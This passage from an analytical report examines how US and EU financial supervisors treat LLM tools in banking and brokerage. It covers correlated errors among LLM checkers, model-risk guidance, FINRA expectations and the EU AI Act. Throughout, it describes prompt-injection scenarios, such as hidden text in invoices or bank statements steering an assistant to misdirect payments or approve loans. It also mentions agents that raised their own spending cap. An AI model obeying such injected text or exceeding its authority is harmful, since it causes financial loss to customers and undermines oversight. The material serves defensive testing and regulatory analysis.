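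The middle value comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge, for each of 1,000 items, whether one sentence follows from another, is neutral towards it or contradicts it. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

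A standard formula, k / (1 + (k − 1) × r), converts this correlation, r, into the number of independent votes that k judges are worth. It gives about 2.2 for Kohli's nine. Across Kohli's three sets of items, the panel was worth 2.2 to 2.5 votes, compared with 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators. The best single model did about as well as the panel on one set and better on the other two.

These models were wrong on about a third of the items, many of which people also disagree about. The correlation for a compliance tool that misses 5% of violations could be higher or lower, so 2.1% is only an illustration. But other studies also found strong correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

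Better models may not solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When models judged other models, they overrated weaker ones, especially those from the same company.

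When several LLMs check the same material, a majority vote can discard a correct answer that only a few of them give. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A surveillance team could review every message that any model flags, which would catch more violations than a vote but also produce more false alarms.

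An attacker can make the correlation worse by looking for text that works on the shared model. If the invoice assistant and its checker both run on that model, the same PDF could fool both. Firms also have a limited choice of suppliers. OpenAI was the most widely used provider in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, with 76% of industry respondents and 48% of regulators using its models, according to Retail Banker International. Customers of the same provider may use different models, but a bank's tool, its checker and its regulator's tool could all have the same weakness.

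### Supervisors' own use of LLMs

Supervisors have adopted these tools more slowly than the firms they oversee. The BIS surveyed 42 authorities in early 2025, and its *Starting with the basics* (2025) reports that most of the generative AI tools they were already using did basic document processing. A year later, two in ten regulators in the Cambridge survey reported advanced AI adoption, less than half the rate among firms, according to Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026). Davis's *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (December 2026) reported that agencies were using AI to monitor exposures and communications.

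FINRA gave all its staff an LLM chat tool called FILLIP in May 2025, and by that October about 40% of them used it each week. Cook says staff have used it to help review the risks of member firms. Other tools summarize public comments on proposed rules and the more than 10,000 investor complaints FINRA receives each year. Cook describes keeping a human in the loop as part of FINRA's controls.

Regulators' LLM tools that read complaints and comments are vulnerable to prompt injection, as the firms' own checkers are, because outsiders write that text. A brokerage, for example, can comment on a rule that would bind it.

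The UK's FCA is exploring the use of AI agents as a "first responder" in its monitoring of wholesale markets, where it handles a billion rows of data a day, according to its *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*. Digital Watch's *FCA outlines AI-driven plan to modernise financial regulation* reports that the FCA also plans to use generative AI to review documents, while leaving regulatory decisions to people. Market data is mostly numbers, so it leaves less room for injected instructions than a firm's written submission does.

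The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US agency that Hsu used to run, used AI to help produce its November 2026 framework for examining banks' use of AI. The OCC states that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. This use carries less injection risk than summarizing documents from banks. But the statement doesn't name the model or describe the review, and an examiner would probably want more detail from a bank that offered the same assurance.

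### Keeping the benefit of reading everything

LLM checkers are still worth using because they can read everything, while people can usually read only a sample. Suppose a brokerage's staff send 50,000 messages a day, 100 of which break the rules, and compliance staff read a random 1,000. Even if they recognize every violation they see, they will find only two on average. An LLM that reads all the messages and misses 30% of the violations will find 70. If it also flags 1% of the harmless messages, compliance staff will have about 570 messages to read instead of 1,000.

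The LLM loses its advantage against a broker who has learned to write prohibited messages that it clears. Compliance staff could use the time they save to review roughly 430 randomly chosen messages that the LLM cleared. A broker who sent 100 prohibited messages would then have a 58% chance of having at least one reviewed, rising to 93% after 300 messages. Ordinary software should pick the sample so that nothing in a message can affect whether a person reads it.

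A second model from another company adds more than a second copy of the first, but the measured correlations suggest that it adds much less than an independent check would. A check that isn't an LLM may add more. In *ReguSim* (2026), LLMs looked for market manipulation in 900 simulated trading records. Logistic regression, an older statistical method that works on numbers, beat them by 18 to 29 percentage points on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Simulated patterns may be easier for a statistical model to learn than real ones, but such a model has no instructions for an injected prompt to override, and its errors are less likely to match an LLM's.

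Structured inputs can also limit what the person under review controls. A money-laundering checker could take amounts, dates and countries directly from the bank's records and treat the customer's explanation as a claim to verify. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a tool that gathers evidence in this way. The tool must cite its evidence, separate facts that support a recommendation from those that contradict it, and respond sensibly when a fact in the case changes. Its citations were valid 98% of the time, but its F1 for deciding which alerts to escalate was 0.62. Staff would still have to check its decisions, even though they could trace its claims easily.

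The firm can use planted test cases to measure how often a checker misses violations, as it could for the clerk who approves payments. If the checker catches all 59 planted violations, the firm can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of similar violations. Some of the test cases should contain hostile text.

Planted cases can also show whether a second check is worth paying for. If a firm runs 1,000 planted violations through two checks that each miss 5%, both checks would miss the same two or three if their errors were independent, and about 21 at the correlation Kohli measured. If both miss close to 50, the second check adds almost nothing.

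## What do financial supervisors in the United States ask for?

US supervisors mostly apply existing rules to LLM tools. Few of their publications mention prompt injection, and most of their recent texts on AI are not binding. Which texts apply depends on the type of firm. The brokerage firm with the invoice assistant answers to FINRA. A bank with the same assistant might answer to the OCC, the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*), and most of those banks also have a federal supervisor.

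### What SR 11-7 asked banks to do

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on model risk management, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The FDIC adopted it in 2017. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had relied on models that underestimated how much losses would coincide in a crisis, and too few independent people had questioned those models.

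The guiding principle of SR 11-7 was "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve described as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. Effective challenge depends on those people's incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on launching an invoice assistant on time has the wrong incentive. A validator who has never tested a PDF with hidden text lacks a necessary skill, and one the accounts department can overrule has too little influence.

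ModelOp, a software vendor, lists three core elements of validation under SR 11-7. An LLM puts a strain on all of them.

Validators assess a model's conceptual soundness by examining its design and the evidence behind it. With a credit scorecard, they can ask why high debt lowers an applicant's score by 30 points and look at the data behind that number. Nobody chose an LLM's weights in this way, and the vendor usually keeps the training data secret. Validators can still assess the system around the model, such as whether a payment rule allows only account numbers from the supplier list.

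In **ongoing monitoring**, the bank checks that the model still works as intended and compares it with alternatives. This catches gradual changes, such as a new type of borrower. It is less suited to catching a vendor's overnight update to an LLM, or a criminal who looks for a document that makes the model fail.

In **outcomes analysis**, the bank compares the model's results with what happened later. If a credit model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default, the bank should expect about 40 defaults. If defaults are independent, more than 52 would occur by chance only about once in 40 times, so 65 would be strong evidence against the model. An LLM's summary of a customer's letter has no later outcome to compare it with, and people who grade a sample of summaries may disagree about what a good one should include.

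Outcomes analysis suits the invoice assistant better, because the bank can check whether each payment reached the right account. But the bank would have to add hostile documents to the test, since its past invoices may not contain any attacks.

### The guidance that replaced it

On 17 April 2026, the three federal agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* reports that the new guidance still covers development, validation, monitoring, model inventories and governance, but gives banks more freedom in how they handle them. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the guidance as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

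The most important change for LLM tools is that the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving." It defines a model as a complex method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules. The guidance therefore covers a statistical fraud model but not an LLM that explains that model's alerts.

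The guidance covers only part of some systems. If a lender uses an LLM to extract figures for a statistical scorecard, the guidance covers the scorecard but not the LLM, which is more opaque and more exposed to untrusted text. A sensible validator would test both.

The OCC withdrew several related documents at the same time, including its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. A bank that bases its approval of an LLM tool on any of these is relying on withdrawn guidance.

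The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. But Patomak quotes them as saying they may still act on violations of law, or on "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from managing model risk badly. An examiner could therefore still criticize a bank for running a dangerous payment system.

In April, the agencies also said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request asks the public for views and imposes no duties. The agencies had made an earlier request on banks' use of AI in 2021, as Greenfield (2022), an OCC official, told Congress. It is unclear whether they have issued the new one. In late September, Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*,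 still summarized the year by saying that the agencies had excluded agentic AI from their guidance.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

Despite the guidance, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking about AI in every routine bank examination by the summer, according to Tolomia (2026), who cites a Reuters report based on three people with knowledge of the matter. Examiners asked about uses such as lending, customer verification and sanctions screening, mainly to gather facts, and did not require particular practices.

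On 4 November, the OCC gave its examiners a common framework in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC uses "super intelligence", a term from an executive order published in October, for everything that federal law previously called artificial intelligence, together with its "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The title is therefore misleading to readers who know "superintelligence" as a word for AI far more capable than people. The OCC's term covers even ordinary fraud models, although the OCC says that its framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems.

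The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups into six pillars. The table applies each pillar to a bank that uses the invoice assistant. Two components appear twice because the OCC assigns each of them to two pillars.

| Pillar | Components | What an examiner might ask about the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | May it create payments, or only extract details? |
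| Risk | Risk classification | What could a wrong payment cost, and could the bank recover the money? |
| Control | Human review; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | What stops it from paying an account that is not on the supplier list? |
| Oversight | Governance; human review; performance monitoring; reporting | Who is accountable for it, and who sees its errors? |
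| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Can staff switch it off and still pay suppliers? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; vendors; internal audit | What evidence shows that the controls still work? |

The OCC suggests classifying each use of the technology by its potential consequences, the authority the bank delegates and the degree of human oversight, rather than by the technology's sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may therefore pose more risk than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists further factors, including whether an action is reversible, how sensitive the data is, how far the bank can explain the system and which other systems depend on it.

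This approach makes sense for prompt injection, because the harm depends heavily on what the compromised tool can do. But a bank could misapply it by considering only what a tool is meant to do. bunq's assistant did not need the power to move money to show a customer a false login request. The OCC refers to an agent's "failure or misuse", so a bank should also consider what an attacker could make the tool do. It should also consider where the tool's output goes. If another agent makes payments based on a drafting tool's output without any review, the drafting tool is part of a payment system.

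#### Opacity and human review

The framework treats opacity as a practical obstacle to compliance. A bank's legal duties stay the same when it uses AI, but Morrison Foerster reports that AI's complexity, opacity and speed may make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a violation. The framework also uses explainability as a factor in classifying risk. Neither point requires a bank to be able to explain an LLM's internal calculations.

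The OCC distinguishes human-in-the-loop review from human-on-the-loop review, in which a person monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. If a payment becomes irreversible within seconds, a person watching a dashboard has no practical ability to stop it, even if they have the authority. The bank would need to hold the payment or require approval first.

#### Permissions as attack surface

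The law firm Morrison Foerster reports that the OCC's cybersecurity component treats the breadth of an agent's permissions and tool access as part of a system's attack surface, which is everything an attacker could use to get in or cause harm. The firm's summary of that component does not mention prompt injection, but limiting permissions and tool access is still the right approach, because each tool a bank connects gives injected text another way to cause harm. An examiner could ask, for example, why an invoice assistant can edit the supplier list.

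The framework's guidance on monitoring covers rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. Suppose the assistant handles 300 invoices a day, or 6,300 in a month of 21 working days. If it sends one payment to a criminal and gets everything else right, its accuracy for the month is 99.98%, and a supervisor who saw only that figure would see no reason to investigate.

#### Testing and auditability

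A bank may base the amount, frequency and independence of its testing on how important the use is. The framework also suggests that a bank adapt its model risk management to systems whose outputs vary between runs or whose vendors keep updating them. In practice, this means running the same test case many times and testing again after an update.

Documentation starts before launch, when a bank may record what the tool should and should not do, who can use it, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person must review or suspend it. An auditor could compare this record with the tool's log. An auditor who finds a change to bank details in the log, when such changes are prohibited in the record, has identified a failure without having to explain the model. The data governance component also covers prompts, outputs and logs, so the bank needs rules on access to and retention of the evidence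 it would use to investigate an incident.

#### What force the framework has

The OCC's framework for bank examiners is not binding and sets no expectations for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks are not expected to use it to assess themselves or required to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Its wording is also cautious, and mostly describes what a bank "may" do or what controls "could" involve.

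Banks will probably pay close attention to the OCC's AI guidance for examiners, because it helps them prepare for what examiners may ask. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, notes that banks typically comply closely with such guidance even though it lacks the legal force of a rule. But neither the OCC's overview of the framework nor Morrison Foerster's summary specifies a passing standard, such as an acceptable attack success rate.

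Pape reports that the state regulators' umbrella group published its own questions, documents and risk tiers for state examiners in September. A state-chartered bank may therefore face different questions than a national bank that uses the same tool.

### What FINRA expects of brokers

FINRA says its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. Its 2026 oversight report mentions the rules on supervision, communications, recordkeeping and fair dealing. If a brokerage uses an LLM to review staff emails as part of its supervisory system, FINRA says the brokerage's procedures may address the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy.

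The report also suggests that firms could store prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and have people regularly check outputs for errors or bias. These are some of the records an auditor would need to trace a wrong payment, though they may not include tool calls. FINRA separately suggests that firms consider how to track AI agents' actions and decisions, monitor their access to systems and data, and restrict what they can do.

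One risk FINRA lists is that an agent may act beyond the user's actual or intended authority. This description covers both a successful prompt injection and the agents that raised their own spending cap without any attacker. In its report's chapter on generative AI, FINRA does not name prompt injection, but it asks firms to consider whether their cybersecurity programmes cover the risks of their own and their vendors' AI tools.

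FINRA's separate resource on prompt injection defines the direct and indirect forms and describes how the risk varies with a firm's size. FINRA warns that an attack on a midsize firm that uses AI in several business units could expose customer data or compromise compliance monitoring. At a large firm, connections to customer databases and trading systems could give an attacker access to far more. The resource leaves the choice of controls to the firm and includes no test to run or target to meet.

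Neither text creates a new rule, and FINRA has since published a 2027 edition of its oversight report. But the underlying rules are binding, and FINRA can discipline members that break them. If a brokerage ignored repeated signs that its email reviewer was missing violations, FINRA could bring a case under Rule 3110, its supervision rule, without having to cite any AI guidance.

### The framework backed by the Treasury

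The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework is more detailed. The Cyber Risk Institute, an industry body, published it in February 2026 as part of a partnership with the US Treasury, with contributions from more than 100 financial institutions. According to *AI in the Crosshairs*, a summary by the law firm Taft, it adapts a general framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and adds 230 control objectives.

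It has four parts: a questionnaire about how far along a firm is in adopting AI, a matrix that matches risks to controls, a guidebook, and a reference guide to the control objectives. The partnership also published a lexicon of AI terms, which should help when a bank, its vendor and its auditor use the same word differently.

A control objective describes what a control should achieve. For the invoice assistant, one might be that only authorized staff can change the list of permitted payees. The firm would then choose a control, such as approval by two people, and keep evidence that it worked. A list of 230 objectives helps a firm avoid overlooking a subject, but the firm could easily spend months on paperwork without ever testing the assistant with a hostile PDF. Neither prompt injection nor any particular standard of explanation appears in Taft's summary.

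The framework is voluntary, but Taft warns that it and FINRA's report could become standards by which others judge a firm. After a loss, for example, a customer's lawyer might ask why the firm had not adopted a control its own industry recommended.

### The duty to give reasons for refusing credit

The clearest US requirement for an explanation comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law from the 1970s. The Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle consumers to a statement of specific reasons when a lender turns them down. The lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. It can include the reasons in that notice or tell the applicant how to request them.

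The lender's statement must give the principal reasons for its decision. Citing internal policies or saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored", a requirement that LLM researchers would call faithfulness.

With a scorecard, the lender can find the reasons by arithmetic. The commentary accepts a method that compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed. The applicant in the earlier example scored 535, and the lender required 560. Suppose the averages were as follows:

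| Factor | This applicant | Average applicant who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Income | +45 | +50 | 5 |
| Years in the same job | +20 | +15 | None |
| Debt | −30 | −5 | 25 |
| Total | 535 | 560 | 25 |

High debt is clearly the main reason. Income fell slightly short, but the applicant's time in the same job made up for it.

An LLM that reads the whole application and recommends a refusal gives no points for individual factors, and the reasons it states may not be the ones that led to its recommendation. The lender could rerun the application with a lower debt figure to see whether the recommendation changes, but to find all the reasons it would have to test every important factor this way, including free-text statements.

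The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) addressed model opacity in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, it took the position that lenders cannot use complex algorithms if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for adverse credit decisions. It also warned that explanation methods applied after a decision only approximate the model, so lenders must be able to validate them. In Circular 2023-03, it added that lenders cannot pick the closest reason from the CFPB's sample form if it does not reflect the actual reason.

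The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check that a circular is still in effect before citing it. The duty comes from the Act and Regulation B and still applies if a circular is withdrawn. Applicants can also sue under the Act for their actual losses and, in an individual case, punitive damages of up to $10,000.

The duty gives little protection against prompt injection. If hidden text in an applicant's bank statement causes an LLM to approve a bad loan, the lender does not have to give anyone a statement of reasons, and the applicant is unlikely to ask for one. The duty also covers only credit, so a bank does not have to give a similar statement when an LLM closes a money-laundering alert or prepares a supplier's payment.

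### How the texts differ

The table sets out how each text treats prompt injection and explanation, and what force it has.

| Text | Prompt injection | Explanation | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (2011) | Predates it | Validators assess whether the concept is sound | Replaced in April 2026 |
| SR 26-2 and Bulletin 2026-13 | Excludes the tools it affects | Similar principles, for other kinds of model | Guidance, not enforceable |
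| Bulletin 2026-54 | Treats agents' permissions as attack surface | A factor in classifying risk | For OCC examiners; sets no expectations for banks |
| FINRA's 2026 chapter on generative AI | Not named | Warns that agents' reasoning can be hard to trace | Not a new rule, but existing rules bind members |
| FINRA's prompt injection resource | Named and defined | Notes that complexity hampers security assessment | Educational |
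| Treasury-backed framework | Absent from Taft's summary | No standard in Taft's summary | Voluntary |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Not named | Specific and accurate reasons for a refusal | Binding law |

### Did removing the old standard help?

Supporters of the April guidance argue that SR 11-7 suited LLMs poorly and was delaying careful adoption. An otherwise critical American Banker article accepts this, saying that SR 11-7 was designed for deterministic statistical models and that applying it rigidly to LLMs created uncertainty about compliance. The American Bankers Association, the industry's trade group, welcomed the new guidance because it left room for responsible innovation.

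A poor standard can also make a tool less safe. Suppose a bank's validation team has 200 hours to spend on the invoice assistant. If it spends 150 trying to document the theory behind a vendor's secret model, it has 50 left for testing hostile invoices and payment rules. A bank that no longer has to satisfy the old checklist can spend more time on work that teaches it more about the tool.

Critics reply that evidence is still needed. The American Banker article predicts that examiners will keep asking, on general safety and soundness grounds, how a bank tests and monitors generative AI and who provides effective challenge. It criticizes the agencies for removing one framework without supplying another. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, similarly argues that banks must deal with the risks even if the technology is changing too fast for definitive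 guidance. Without a replacement framework, a bank has to guess what an examiner will accept, and examiners may differ.

The article cites as support an opinion from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO concluded that SR 11-7 was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, even though it was labeled guidance. The opinion does not show that banks had a legal duty to follow SR 11-7, because the Act determines which agency statements must go to Congress for possible review, and its definition of a rule can include statements that bind nobody. The critics have better evidence in how examinations work in practice, including the questions that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were already asking by the summer.

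The OCC's November framework addresses part of the criticism. It tells national banks which subjects their examiners may raise, and it says that certain model risk principles may be useful for the systems that the April guidance left out. But the framework is the OCC's own, so it does not settle what a Federal Reserve or FDIC examiner will ask. It also leaves each bank to decide how much evidence is enough.

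On balance, the agencies were right to stop treating an LLM like a credit scorecard, but they should not have let the exclusion stand alone for more than six months. They could have issued a short common standard asking banks for a few things they can already do, such as testing with hostile documents, using controls outside the model to limit an agent's permissions, and recording the full context of consequential actions. These measures don't require explaining an LLM's weights and are unlikely to become obsolete with the next model.

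There is also a dispute over how easily examiners should be able to act on their findings. The OCC has revised its policies on enforcement and on "matters requiring attention", which are formal notices that a bank must correct a problem. According to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*, the changes focus examiners on issues that materially affect safety, soundness and legal compliance. They also let the OCC act against a large or complex bank over practices that would not bring the same response at a community bank.

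The argument for this is that examiners should not spend time on minor paperwork faults. But one misdirected payment of $18,400 would not materially affect a large bank, even if it exposed a weakness that a criminal could exploit thousands of times. An examiner who waited for a material loss would act too late. The examiner would need to base the argument on what the weakness could cause, which is how the OCC's own framework suggests classifying risk.

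Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged federal regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticize banks. The senator warned that these policies could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks. According to Pape, state attorneys general have asked Congress to take the opposite approach from the agencies on agentic AI.

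## What do supervisors in Europe, the United Kingdom and Asia ask for?

The European Union has an AI law with binding duties on resistance to attack and on explanation. These cover only some financial tools, and most of the duties do not apply until December 2027. The UK, Singapore and Hong Kong rely on general rules and on guidance.

### Which financial tools the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Two kinds listed in the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, matter most to banks and insurers: systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

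An LLM that recommends whether to lend to a person is therefore high-risk, but the same LLM assessing a company is not. The invoice assistant, bunq's chat assistant and a tool that closes money-laundering alerts also fall outside both descriptions. All three read text from outsiders, and the invoice assistant could send money to a criminal. The Act's strongest security duties therefore don't apply to some of the tools most exposed to prompt injection, although DORA, the EU's general rules on financial firms' technology, still does.

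The boundary is also odd for a lender that uses an LLM to extract figures from documents and a scorecard to make the decision. Many scorecards use logistic regression, and *The AI Revolution* (2026), a report by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that the European Commission has expressly excluded that technique from its definition of AI. The Act may therefore cover the LLM but not the scorecard, whereas the US agencies' April guidance on model risk covers the scorecard but not the LLM.

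The Act exempts a listed system from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, so the lender might argue that copying figures from a bank statement is too minor a task to count. The provider must document that assessment before launch, and authorities can ask to see it. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile individuals. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification also make this argument difficult because, according to the law firm William Fry, they treat a system that evaluates creditworthiness as high-risk whatever else it does.

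### What the Act requires of a high-risk system

The Act's article on security covers prompt injection without naming it. *Article 15*, as published by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorized third parties to alter their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. It also lists types of attack, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes.

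A loan applicant might hide text in a bank statement so that the lender's LLM recommends approval. The applicant has permission to submit the statement but not to direct the model, so this looks like the kind of attack the article describes. A statement with a false salary and no hidden instructions would be ordinary fraud, and the article would probably not apply, because the applicant has not exploited a weakness in the system.

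The article requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but sets no maximum attack success rate. It also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Providers must declare accuracy figures in the system's instructions, but a lender should also ask for results from tests with hostile documents.

Other duties fall on the deployer, the organization using the system. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also tell people when they are subject to a high-risk system. If they have reason to think the system puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. A lender that found hidden text changing its loan decisions might have to take all these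 steps, especially if it had wrongly refused loans as a result.

Deployers must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months. Banks keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires, and they can meet the Act's general monitoring duty by following that law's rules on internal governance. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but the quality of the monitoring then depends on rules that legislators mostly wrote before banks used LLMs.

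### When these duties start

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for credit and insurance systems. Legislators gave as one reason the late arrival of technical standards, which are supposed to help firms work out what an "appropriate" level of security means.

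Some systems may be exempt from the duties for much longer. If a lender puts a system into service before 2 December 2027, the Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Under the amending regulation, this exemption also covers other units of the same type and model, so a vendor that sold a credit tool to one bank in November 2027 could keep selling it to others in 2028 without meeting the new requirements.

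This rule suits a product with a fixed design better than it suits an LLM tool. A vendor might replace the underlying model twice a year without changing the screens or the system prompt. The regulation doesn't specify whether that is a significant change. It probably should be, because a new model can change both the tool's decisions and its resistance to attack. But that reading gives a lender a reason to keep an old model to avoid the Act's security duty, even though newer models have generally resisted prompt injection better.

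Most of the Act's duties on transparency towards users took effect on the original date, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. A bank's chatbot must make clear that it is an AI system unless this is obvious. This disclosure would not have helped a customer in the bunq test, who would have known that the assistant was AI but had no reason to suspect that a stranger had influenced its reply.

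### What a refused customer can ask for now

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gave customers a right to an explanation before the AI Act did. It entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that right in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment found the customer insufficiently creditworthy.

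The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either. The Court suggested that a firm might instead explain how far the result would have changed with different personal data. If a firm objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the customer's interests against the firm's.

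A lender that uses a scorecard can easily follow the Court's suggestion. The applicant who scored 535 lost 30 points for debt and needed 560 to pass. The lender can truthfully say that the application would have passed if it had lost 5 points or fewer for debt.

With an LLM, the lender has to find the answer by experiment. Suppose the applicant pays €900 a month on existing debts. The lender runs the application 50 times, and the LLM recommends refusal in 46 of them. It then changes the figure to €400 wherever it appears, runs the application another 50 times and gets 7 refusals. The lender can now tell the applicant that lower debt payments would probably have changed the result. (These counts are invented.)

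In 4 of the experiment's first 50 runs, the LLM recommended approval on identical information, so chance played some part in the refusal. An honest account of the procedure "actually applied" would have to mention this. A lender that would be embarrassed to disclose it has a good reason to let a scorecard make the decision.

The GDPR right is limited to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender may avoid it if a loan officer really makes the decision. A nominal human role may not be enough. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it. The EU was still negotiating changes to the GDPR in August 2026, according to White & Case.

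### Does the AI Act's own right to explanation apply yet?

The AI Act adds a broader right to an explanation. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, so it can apply even when a person makes the final decision. An affected person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

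A lender would have to explain what the LLM contributed, but not its internal calculations. For example, the lender could say that the LLM summarized the applicant's bank statements and recommended refusal, and that a loan officer agreed because the applicant had high debt.

The starting date of this right to explanation is open to dispute. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026. White & Case points out that the postponement covers only the chapter containing the main high-risk duties, and the right to explanation is in a different chapter. On that reading, a refused applicant can already use it.

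But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed chapter, so arguably no credit tool has that status before December 2027. The provision on older systems supports this view. Under that provision, the whole regulation, not just one chapter, applies to an older system only if its design changes significantly after the start date, and every credit tool in use today counts as an older system. This second reading seems to fit the text better, but it would leave the right with almost no effect for more than a year after its official start, which legislators are unlikely to have wanted. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, a lender would be sensible to provide the explanation on request, since C-203/22 already requires much the same work.

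### What European supervisors say about agents

Supervisors in the EU have so far mostly watched AI agents without writing rules for them. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts common standards for EU banks, monitors the use of agents. EBA (2025) found in a survey that 55% of banks already used general-purpose or agentic AI in processes that involve consumers, such as fraud alerts and support for call centre staff. In November 2025, the EBA also compared the AI Act with EU banking and payments law and, according to Latham & Watkins, found no significant contradictions and no need for new guidelines. Without such guidelines, banks have little help in applying the Act to an LLM.

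The European Central Bank (ECB) has expressed more concern. According to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026), nearly nine in ten of the euro area's largest banks now use generative AI. ECB president Christine Lagarde said in a Frankfurt speech that most uses still involve limited autonomy, but that agents are beginning to get more discretion in areas such as trading strategies. In November, the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for euro area finance ministers, described AI as a key driver of banks' competitiveness and a potential risk to financial stability.

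The ECB has also required the largest banks to submit cybersecurity action plans within months, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI enabled cybersecurity threats*. This requirement concerns criminals who use AI to attack banks rather than those who attack a bank's own AI, so a bank could submit an excellent plan without testing its AI assistant against a payment reference that contains malicious instructions.

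The industry has been more specific. In June, a paper by a European financial industry group, EFR (2026), listed indirect prompt injection among the distinctive risks of agents. It recommended least privilege, human approval for high-impact actions and records that let staff trace an agent's actions from start to finish. These measures match the defences that have performed best in tests, but the group can't require anyone to adopt them.

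### The United Kingdom's reliance on existing rules

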